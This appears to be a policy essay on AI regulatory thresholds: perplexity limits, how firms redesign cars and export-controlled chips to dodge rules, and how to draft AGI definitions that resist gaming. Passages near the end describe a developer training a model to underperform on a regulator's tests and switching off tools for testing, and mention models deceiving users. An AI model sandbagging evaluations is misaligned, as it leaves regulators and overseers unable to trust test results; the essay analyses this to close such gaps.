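In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and doesn't depend on choosing particular tasks (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). He also proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet an agreed milestone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar call on November 30.

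A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose a text continues with two particular tokens, and the model had given the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The product is 1/16, which is the same as giving each token 1/4. The perplexity is therefore 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave both tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. The general formula is:

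perplexity = exp(average of −ln(probability given to each actual token))

Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Here it is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. Pretraining loss is the loss measured before reinforcement learning, after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative" abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, though he doesn't know what they will be.

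When a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with fewer operations, training compute falls but loss stays the same. McCandlish's statement about the Claude models suggests that such savings are already a practical problem for compute thresholds.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models on code that the company had kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards. A developer whose model had a loss of 0.76 would take almost three years to reach 0.70 at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape could be an artefact of measurement, and notes that OpenAI's test set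 was small.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer responded in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models, using Anthropic's internal score for overall capability:

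| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses though they came out almost three years apart, so a limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

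Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. Among openly available reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about 52% as fast as the scores of the best open models overall. If the leading companies' private models behave the same way, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because companies would move researchers and chips to the kinds of training the limit didn't restrict.

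Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. For example, a model that gives the correct token 80% probability has a loss of about 0.22 on that token. If its developer flattens all its probabilities so that the correct token gets 60%, the loss rises to 0.51, but the model still ranks the same token first. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves the related point that the more accurate of two models doesn't always have the lower perplexity, because perplexity also depends on confidence. An inspector with access to the model could reverse simple flattening, but subtler changes to training would be harder to find.

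Differences between companies can distort the comparison even if nobody cheats. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single token and has a perplexity of 16, while the other splits it into two tokens, gives each 1/4, and has a perplexity of 4. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so an unadjusted limit would stop Anthropic sooner (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix this if both companies used the same text. They currently don't, and only the shapes of their loss curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

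Kaplan's third objection is that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks on which models practise, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds Anthropic's point that companies could spend the pause finding better training methods, so their models might improve abruptly once the limit was lifted.

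Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports some of the company's own figures and its plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These measures cover more of what matters than loss does, but they bring back the arguments over which tests to use and how to run them. Loss would work better as an early check, followed by capability tests after training.

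Pachocki's proposal is voluntary, but a company could make a loss limit binding in California by writing it into its published framework, at least for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The company would also need to define the milestone that lifts the limit. Pachocki suggests using a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Developers could therefore agree on the loss at which to stop but disagree about whether a new monitor was good enough to continue.

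## Who gains from moving a system across the line, and how do firms respond?

Kaplan's worry that developers would make a model's loss look worse assumes that they would gain by doing so. A company will go to that trouble only if the new classification is worth more than it costs to get. Reclassification pays when:

B > C + p × F

B is the benefit of the new classification, C is the cost of the redesign, p is the chance that the authorities detect a violation, and F is the penalty.

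A hypothetical developer would save $40 million by staying below a legal threshold. Doing so costs $15 million, and the penalty for a violation is $100 million. If the chance of detection is 0.2, the expected penalty is $20 million and the total expected cost is $35 million, so the developer gains $5 million on average. At 0.25 it breaks even, and at 0.3 it loses $5 million on average.

This assumes that a developer keeps the $40 million even if the authorities catch it. If it has to give the money back, its expected benefit at a detection rate of 0.2 falls to $32 million, less than the $35 million cost.

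If the developer can lawfully redesign the model to fall below the threshold, it spends $15 million to save $40 million, and the size of the fine, F, doesn't matter because none is due. F can also be small. California's SB 53 caps it at $1 million per violation, so with one violation the hypothetical developer would profit even if it were certain to be caught, unless lawsuits or lost customers cost it much more than the fine. The gain, B, can be very large. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were worth over $4 billion a year at a time when a finding of AGI would have ended them.

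### Who wants the label

| Party | Does it want the system to count as general AI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Licensor that can end a licence when AGI arrives | Yes | It stops sharing its technology or revenue |
| Licensee | No | It keeps its access |
| Developer under a safety law | No | It has fewer duties |
| Marketing department | Yes | The label attracts customers and investors |
| State under a treaty cap | No for its own systems, yes for a rival's | It can build more |
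| Regulator seeking authority | Yes | It can supervise more companies |

These tendencies have exceptions. A large developer may welcome duties that its smaller rivals can't afford to meet, and a regulator with few staff may prefer a narrow definition.

One company can be licensor, regulated developer and marketer at once, so it may want to call the same system general AI in its advertisements but not in its filings. No AI company is known to have given one system opposite labels in two legal documents, but OpenAI has come fairly close. Its contract with Microsoft had defined AGI as "highly autonomous". Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI", and a few months later the company argued that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. However, Altman may have been using another definition, and long-range autonomy had its own meaning in OpenAI's framework.

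The car industry has a clearer example. *Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2010) recounts that Chile once taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks. Manufacturers soon offered a panel truck with glass windows in place of the panels and upholstered seats in the back, which was taxed as a truck but used as a family car. In Indonesia, where motorcycles had the tax advantage, manufacturers produced one with three wheels and benches for up to eight passengers.

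### Japanese cars that gained weight

Stories like these don't show how common such behaviour is, but economists have measured it for cars, because governments publish the weight and fuel economy of every model.

Japan's fuel-economy targets fall in steps as cars get heavier. Between 2001 and 2008, the target was 13 kilometres per litre for a car just under 1,520 kilograms and 10.5 for a car at exactly that weight, so a few extra kilograms could lower the target by almost a fifth. Each manufacturer had to meet the average target for all the cars it sold.

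In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2014) used government data on all new car models sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, about 1,200 to 1,700 versions a year. They sorted the cars into 10-kilogram weight groups and fitted a smooth curve to the number in each group, leaving out the groups at the steps. The curve estimates how many cars of each weight there would have been without the steps, so any excess at a step suggests that manufacturers added weight to reach it.

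At 1,520 kilograms there were 3.75 times as many versions as the curve predicted, and at 2,020 kilograms there were 8.5 times as many. Ito and Sallee estimate that the rule led manufacturers to make about 10% of vehicles heavier, by 110 kilograms on average. This may be an underestimate, since the method assumes that no car moved up more than one step.

When the government moved the weight steps in 2009, the clusters of cars moved to the new steps, which suggests that cars don't cluster at those weights for engineering reasons.

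The added weight worked against the rule's purpose, because heavier cars burn more fuel. They are also more dangerous to people outside them. Ito and Sallee roughly estimate the safety cost at $1 billion a year, or 103 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars.

Japan took weight into account because a single target would have been much harder for large cars to meet. California's revenue test for AI developers has a similar purpose, and it also gives companies near the line a reason to stay on one side. It is uncertain how many would. The studies that Ito and Sallee cite found that American livestock farms shrank to stay under a federal size threshold, but did not find that firms changed size to escape the Clean Air Act.

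In 2009 Japan also began paying buyers a subsidy of about $1,000 for any individual model that met its new target. Most ordinary cars that qualified had become both heavier and more efficient. Most of the very small "kei" cars that qualified had become more efficient and slightly lighter. Their targets hardly varied with weight, so manufacturers gained little by adding it. Kei buyers may simply care more about fuel, but the difference is what one would expect if manufacturers were responding to the steps in the targets.

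### A tenth of a mile per gallon

The United States taxes inefficient cars through the Gas Guzzler Tax, which rises in steps as fuel economy falls. The tax is $4,500 on a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon and $5,400 on one rated at 14.4. Sallee and Slemrod obtained the tax authority's list of every car on which the tax had been paid. For 1991 to 2009, when every step was at a rating ending in .5, they found 150 models exactly at a step, where the lower tax applies, and 99 just below one. If both ratings had been equally likely, the probability of a gap that large would have been 0.0007.

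The largest response was at 22.5 miles per gallon, where the tax disappears. The overall distribution of ratings implied that 57% of the models within one mile per gallon of that line would be above it, but 82% were. Cars too efficient to owe the tax showed no such clustering, and neither did light trucks, which are exempt.

Manufacturers can raise a rating slightly with slippery lubricants, a spoiler or panels under the car. Some sports cars make the driver shift from first gear straight to fourth at certain speeds, and many people believe the feature is there to reduce the tax. Drivers can buy kits to disable it.

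Firms can respond quickly, as carmakers did in Canada. In March 2007 the government surprised them with taxes and rebates that depended on fuel economy, again in steps. Among 2007 models that were slightly short of a better step and whose rating changed for 2008, 26 landed at or just past the step and only three just short of it.

These changes saved some fuel, unlike the extra weight in Japan. But Sallee and Slemrod calculate that the last-minute adjustments to escape the American tax did more harm than good, because manufacturers spent money on small improvements to cars near a tax step and had no tax reason to make equally useful improvements to other cars.

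Nobody can yet run this test on AI models, because too few are near any one threshold and outsiders' estimates of training compute are too imprecise to distinguish a model just below 10^26 operations from one just above. Sam McCandlish has said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models each took less than 10^26 operations, which could reflect deliberate avoidance but is at least as consistent with more efficient training. Still, car manufacturers responded to differences of a few hundred dollars per vehicle, so it would be surprising if AI developers ignored thresholds worth millions.

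### Chips designed for a regulation

The closest evidence about AI comes from the chips that train it. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, began requiring licences to sell the most advanced chips to China. A chip needed a licence only if it reached two limits. The first was a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800. The second limit was on the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, which Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives as 600 gigabytes per second.

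Nvidia's A100 and H100 reached the limits on both performance score and data exchange speed, so the company made versions for China, the A800 and H800, that exchanged data more slowly. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the new speed as 400 gigabytes per second for both chips, while *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives 300 for the H800. Either figure is well below the limit, so Nvidia didn't need to reduce the performance score.

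In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test. According to its announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the performance limit would apply on its own, and a new limit on "performance density" would "preempt future workarounds". Performance density is the performance score divided by the chip's area. Without the density limit, a manufacturer could have replaced one restricted chip with several small, efficient ones that each scored below 4,800.

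Export Compliance Daily reported that the detailed thresholds cover dense chips with scores as low as 1,600. For example, a chip that scores 2,000 on 500 square millimetres has a density of 4 and is covered, because the limit at that score is 3.2. A chip with the same score on 800 square millimetres has a density of 2.5 and is not covered. BIS also required exporters to notify it of certain chips just below the main limits, so that it could decide within 25 days whether to demand a licence.

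Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had fewer processing cores than the H100, which brought it under the new limits. But it kept very fast memory, which the rule didn't measure. Fast memory is particularly useful for inference. In 2024 BIS restricted sales of such memory to China, but Nvidia could still sell the H20 with the memory already inside.

By May 2025 BIS had required a licence for the H20 itself, and Nvidia was planning another chip, the B30, with a different kind of memory. In August the government approved H20 sales in exchange for 15% of the proceeds. This gave it a financial interest in approving sales that BIS was supposed to judge on security grounds. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress may want to examine whether the arrangement was legal, since US law forbids BIS to charge fees for export licences.

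The sequence later reversed, with the government approving a chip before it set the thresholds. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) recounts that President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review of licences that officials had previously presumed they would refuse. It applied to chips with a performance score below 21,000, more than four times the 2022 limit, and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A presidential proclamation added a 25% tariff, and the think tank CNAS (2026) found that only the H200 and one chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD fell under both the rule and the tariff.

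The January rule also made it harder to design a chip to get around the numerical limits. It covered only chips already on sale in the United States, and a company could ship no more than half as many to China as it had shipped to American customers. A chip made only for China would therefore have had a quota of zero. Exporters also had to explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment.

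| Rule | What it used | Nvidia's next product for China | What changed in the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Performance score and data exchange between chips | A800 and H800 | Slower data exchange |
| October 2023 | Performance score and density | H20 | Fewer cores, but fast memory |
| By May 2025 | The H20 by name | B30 (planned) | Different memory |
| January 2026 | Performance score and memory bandwidth | H200 | Nothing |
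| November 2026 | Location and ownership of data centres, as well as the chip | Too recent to tell | Too recent to tell |

The last row covers a different way around the controls. A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one abroad (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia*, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a rule that requires exporters and data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers. It also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule took effect on 19 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). It calls the chips "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors", following the September order on terminology, but regulates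 the same kind of hardware as before.

Companies can also change who owns them. In 2020 the Chinese company Huawei, which was under US restrictions, sold its Honor business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government. BIS did not put Honor on its restricted list, so Honor could deal with American suppliers again.

By late 2026 official policy and sales had diverged. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of BIS had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, an example of regulators not wanting to use all their authority. Yet on 18 November Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped the sales.

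### How long a redesign stays legal

Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 lawfully and openly. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, could not fine the company for this, so she threatened to shorten the time it could profit from such designs. If Nvidia redesigned a chip around a particular line to enable AI work, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

In practice, blocking the H800 took longer. *The H20 Problem*, from the American think tank IFP, says that the chip was on the market for nearly seven months before the government blocked it, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and H20s.

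The delay affects the inequality through B. Suppose a redesigned chip costs $15 million to develop and earns an extra $5 million a month, so it pays for itself in three months. The firm loses money if the regulator responds within a week, but makes a $20 million profit if the response takes seven months. Responding that quickly also has a drawback. Companies complained to BIS that they needed more time and consultation to understand its rules. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS replied that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

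### Redesign, deception and the purpose of the rule

CSIS separates "legal circumvention", such as the H800, from "illegal evasion", such as smuggling. Sales by the American software company Cadence fell into the second category. In July 2025 the company pleaded guilty over sales of chip-design tools to a Chinese military university on the US restricted list, and it paid about $213 million in penalties.

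Some conduct is harder to classify. CSIS points out that manufacturers could understate a chip's data speed, which would be a false statement, or market chips with "configurable" speeds that the buyer could raise after the sale. A manufacturer may describe a configurable chip honestly even though it meets the limit only on the day of export, much as the Mogami-class cruisers met a gun limit until Japan replaced their guns. An AI developer could do something similar by turning off a model's tools for a legal test and letting customers turn them on again. Training the model to fail the test on purpose, however, would be deception, because the score would understate what the model could do.

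A lawful redesign may or may not do harm. Sometimes the manufacturer changes exactly what the legislators wanted changed, as with the kei cars that became more efficient. The heavier Japanese cars were just as lawful but defeated the purpose of the rule.

The H800 and H20 fall between these cases. BIS wanted to limit China's ability to train advanced AI, and slower data exchange between chips makes it harder to train a model on thousands of them at once. But the H800 was still good enough for DeepSeek to train on. The H20 lost more of the performance that matters for training, so the 2023 rule partly achieved its aim, though the chip remained well suited to running finished models.

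The same distinction applies to a developer that reduces its training compute from 1.2 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^25 operations to avoid California's law. If the smaller model is less able to help with a cyberattack, the threshold has reduced the danger, whatever the developer's motive. If the developer used distillation to keep the same abilities, the public faces the same danger but the law requires fewer safeguards. The compute figure is the same in both cases, so a regulator would have to test the model to tell them apart.

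## How could a definition of general AI be drafted to resist gaming?

A regulator can test a model that stays just below a threshold only if the law gives it some authority over that model. A ban on the most capable AI is harder to draft because it must define a system that nobody is known to have built and that nobody could safely test.

### What the proposed bans cover

An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), treated "AGI" and "artificial superintelligence" both as names for AI that outperforms human reasoning. Later drafts usually separate the two and focus on superintelligence.

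In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless its development stops, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It defines superintelligence as AI with enough "superhuman cognitive performance" to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and unauthorised work beyond its limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so inspectors would never have to apply the definition.

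Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capability, but a model's abilities are hard to predict before training. They therefore settle for limiting compute, as Belfield (2024) does in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

The draft also limits chips, so that nobody can carry out a large training run in secret. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second, so they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level above which training needs approval, and two years to reach 10^24.

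A group of chips also counts if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. If a manufacturer sold a chip with the H100's memory but a quarter of its speed, a limit on speed alone would allow 64 of them outside monitored facilities, while the memory limit would allow only 16. Developers would have to count operations as 16-bit equivalents or in the number format they used, whichever gave the higher total, so switching formats wouldn't reduce the count.

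In September 2025 US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Under the bill, an AI is a superintelligence if it has all three of the following characteristics, or could easily be modified to have them. The first is that it can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments. The second is that it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks". The third is that it may be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

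Developers' duties under the bill depend on training compute, not on that definition. Developers that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a government testing programme, and would pay at least $1 million for each day they failed to. The programme would help Congress judge whether superintelligence was likely. MIRI's commentary *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) found only "a handful of small issues" with the bill.

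Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a similar combination in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He uses "AGI" for AI that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent, and would treat AI that lacks one of these qualities more leniently. This definition excludes narrow tools such as programs that predict protein shapes. It also lets developers qualify for lenient treatment by limiting any one of the three qualities, and autonomy is probably the easiest to limit. A developer could make its system ask for approval every ten minutes, then let customers switch the requests off. The words "can easily be modified to exhibit" in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would still cover that system.

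Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence in September 2026, and their wording changed within weeks. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included AI that could "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The press release of 3 September, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence". Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill introduced on 23 September covers AI that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, as well as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

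The choice between "match" and "beat" could decide whether a product already on sale is illegal. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman thought it could qualify as AGI. If he was right, it might have counted as superintelligence under the summary's wording. Under the later wording, a prosecutor would have to show that it beat people at most tasks. Leaving "most" undefined is riskier here than in a contract, because violators could go to prison for up to 20 years and American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid.

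The bill would also pause work on models trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department had set rules. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would ban AI with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify its own functions. Scher and colleagues note that current models already lie to their users, so the word "deceive" might cover most chatbots. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, writes that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that a British bill has the same aim.

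One American statute already refers to AGI. The annual defence act of December 2025 set up a Pentagon committee on future AI, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. Lawfare points out that the committee's work includes planning for AGI, which the act doesn't define. The missing definition does little harm because the committee reports to Congress and writes policies, and no company gains or loses a right under the act when AGI arrives.

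### Widening what a rule covers

The chip limits in MIRI's draft use alternative tests, so exceeding either the speed limit or the memory limit is enough. Hawley, Blumenthal and Aguirre instead require every characteristic. Suppose three tests each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly include 10% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent:

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models included |
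|---|---|---|
| Meeting any one test is enough | 0.2³ = 0.8% | 1 − 0.9³ = 27% |
| A model must meet all three | 1 − 0.8³ = 49% | 0.1³ = 0.1% |

Real tests often make the same mistakes, so using several would help less than if their errors were independent. Using several also captures more harmless models, which matters less if a regulator can exempt them quickly. The EU has a version of the multiple-test approach, since the European Commission can designate models below the EU's compute threshold. California's legislature considered a benchmark-equivalence test for SB 1047 but dropped it.

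A definition based on purpose, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, still covers things that are renamed or newly invented. This approach is difficult to copy for general AI because a developer can truthfully claim hundreds of purposes. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by inferring the purpose from the size of the training run.

An anti-avoidance rule lets officials disregard an arrangement made mainly to escape a legal category. Tax authorities have used such rules for years. Britain has had one for "abusive" tax arrangements since 2013, and officials must ask an independent panel for its opinion before applying it. MIRI's draft forbids governments to "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips to evade this requirement". Sanders and Casar would punish attempts to "circumvent" their ban.

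These rules can cover tricks that drafters did not foresee, but they leave developers less sure which design choices are lawful. A developer that trains a smaller model to save electricity looks much like one that does so to escape a threshold. Officials could decide on firmer grounds if they also had to show that the smaller model was about as capable as the one it replaced.

### Proof and judgement

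A rebuttable presumption, such as the EU's for large models or START I's for bombers, places the burden of proof on whoever has the evidence. It discourages developers from keeping their evidence vague, because their duties continue until the doubt is resolved. However, developers of harmless models also have to prove their case, and officials have to review it. A similar presumption in a contract can discourage obstruction. If one company refuses to let experts test a system, the experts can assume that the result would have been bad for that company.

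Expert determination takes the decision away from a company that profits from it, but the experts need criteria that both sides have seen. OpenAI and Microsoft published no criteria for their 2025 panel. The British tax panel publishes anonymised opinions, so advisers can see which schemes it considers unreasonable. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, describes a draft American bill that defines a category of "independent verification organizations". However, developers can use published criteria as training targets. It may also be hard to find people who understand the leading models but have no financial or career ties to a company that makes them.

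### Keeping the numbers current

Belfield expected compute thresholds to rise so that they would cover only a few of the largest models. Scher and colleagues worry that a limit meant to keep AI below a certain ability would have to fall as training becomes more efficient. Both positions make sense, because Belfield treats the threshold as a way to limit paperwork, while Scher and colleagues treat it as a safety limit. Officials who can update the threshold need to know which purpose it serves.

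Delegating the power to change a definition helps the rule keep pace with redesigns. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. After thirty days, the United States and China would both have to approve the change, so either could restore the old threshold by refusing. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's process is much slower, because the energy secretary could only propose a new definition of the models it covers, and Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. But a faster process also carries a risk, because a company would need to persuade fewer people to change the definition.

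An expiry date forces lawmakers to revisit an old definition, but they may let the whole rule lapse instead of repairing it. In 1994 Congress banned certain semi-automatic rifles, partly by listing features such as bayonet mounts. Manufacturers removed enough features to sell very similar rifles, and the ban expired in 2004 without a replacement. The testing programme in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, so a company that opposed the programme could wait for it to expire.

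Graded duties reduce the reward for staying below any one threshold. The hypothetical developer could save $40 million by spending $15 million on a lawful redesign. If the law imposed the same duties in four steps worth $10 million each, avoiding one step would save only $10 million, less than the redesign costs. The developer would still gain if the redesign took it below two steps at once. MIRI's draft has only two thresholds. It requires approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP and imposes a ban above 10^24. Adding steps also adds boundaries that must be defined and measurements that can be disputed.

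### Two illustrative clauses

The following clauses are illustrations that combine these methods, and nobody has used them. The contract clause is for an investor whose share of a developer's revenue shrinks as the developer's AI improves:

> 1. The Developer pays the Investor 20% of its revenue. The rate falls by five percentage points each time the Panel finds that the Developer's AI has passed one of the four Tests in the Schedule.
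> 2. The Developer's AI means any AI that the Developer or its affiliates control, under any name, whether released or not. It includes several systems working together.
> 3. The AI passes a Test if it completes 80% of a fresh sample of the listed tasks to a professional standard, within the stated time and budget.
> 4. Each party appoints one Panel member, and those two appoint a third. The Panel decides by majority within 90 days and gives reasons.
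> 5. Either party may request each Test once a year. A lower rate applies from the date of the request. If a party obstructs a Test, the Panel may assume the result that is worse for that party.
> 6. All payments end on 31 December 2032.

The statutory clause places duties on developers:

> 1. A developer must report any model before training it with more than 10^25 operations, and must test and secure any covered model.
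> 2. A model is covered if its training takes more than 10^26 operations, if it reaches the reference score on the Regulator's tests, or if the Regulator designates it as equally capable and publishes reasons.
> 3. A developer may show that a model above 10^26 operations is much less capable than other covered models. The developer's duties continue until the Regulator agrees.
> 4. A model's total operations include later training and the training of any teacher model under the same control. Models that one group of companies operates together count as one.
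> 5. The Regulator may disregard an arrangement if a main purpose was to avoid this Act and the AI remains about as capable.
> 6. A copy used only for national defence or scientific research is exempt. All other copies are covered, including those used internally.
> 7. The Regulator may change these numbers for up to 180 days. Longer changes need the legislature's approval. After five years, only the duty to report continues unless the legislature renews the rest.

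### Five attacks on the clauses

| Attack | Contract clause | Statutory clause |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a system | Fails | Succeeds if unrelated companies supply the parts |
| Changing the test | Partly succeeds | Partly succeeds |
| Delaying a declaration | Mostly fails | Mostly fails |
| Renaming the product | Fails | Fails |
| Using an exemption | Fails, as there are none | Partly succeeds |

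Neither clause depends on what anyone calls the AI, so a company could not change its payments or duties by marketing its system as AGI, Super Intelligence or anything else.

If one group of companies operates three models together, each trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the statute treats them as a single model of 1.8 × 10^26. But three unrelated companies could each sell one of these models to a customer who connects them. Under Sun and colleagues' distinction, the customer has built a new system without training a model. The regulator could designate the models separately only if each was capable enough on its own. Making the customer responsible would close the gap but would also put duties on ordinary businesses that connect a few programs.

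The developer wants to pass the contract's tests. Fresh tasks stop it from memorising answers, but it can still train heavily on similar tasks and produce AI that does well on the sampled tasks and poorly at the rest of the job. It can also retake the tests until it passes by luck. If a system that ought to fail has a 10% chance of passing, six yearly attempts give it a 47% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.9^6 ≈ 0.47). Requiring two passes in a row would reduce this risk but delay the finding for a system that deserves to pass.

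Under the statute, the developer wants a low score. It could train a model to underperform on the regulator's tests and use outputs from another company's model to stay below 10^26 operations. The model would then fall below both automatic thresholds. The regulator could still designate it, but would first have to suspect that the scores were wrong. This is probably the most serious gap in either clause, and better wording can't close it without better tests.

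Delay is easier to deal with. If the developer in the contract earns $20 billion a year, each test is worth $1 billion a year. An investor who delayed a finding for 90 days would then gain about $250 million, but if the finding were backdated, it would have to return the money and could keep only the interest. The investor could still challenge the panel in court, hoping the developer would settle for less. Under the statute, the duties apply during a dispute, so a developer gains little by prolonging one, though it could try to delay the vote needed to keep a stricter number after 180 days.

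The statutory exemption applies to each copy separately, so giving one copy to a defence ministry would not exempt the copy on public sale. An exemption for research is harder to limit, because a company could keep a powerful model in its laboratory, use it only for science, and sell the drugs it helped to design. Withdrawing the exemption whenever someone sold the results would also affect a university that patented a discovery.

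### Doing without the term

The contract clause never mentions AGI, and two companies could simplify it further by removing the tests, roughly as OpenAI and Microsoft did in April 2026. The drawback is that their new terms stay the same whatever happens. If AI that met the definition in OpenAI's Charter appeared in 2027, Microsoft would still keep its licence until 2032.

Lawmakers can avoid defining general AI by prohibiting specific harms, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many gaps in their own laws before agreeing on which capabilities to prohibit. But rules about harm have thresholds too. Schwab and colleagues find that incident-reporting rules lack a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report, so splitting a large incident into smaller ones could also get around these rules.

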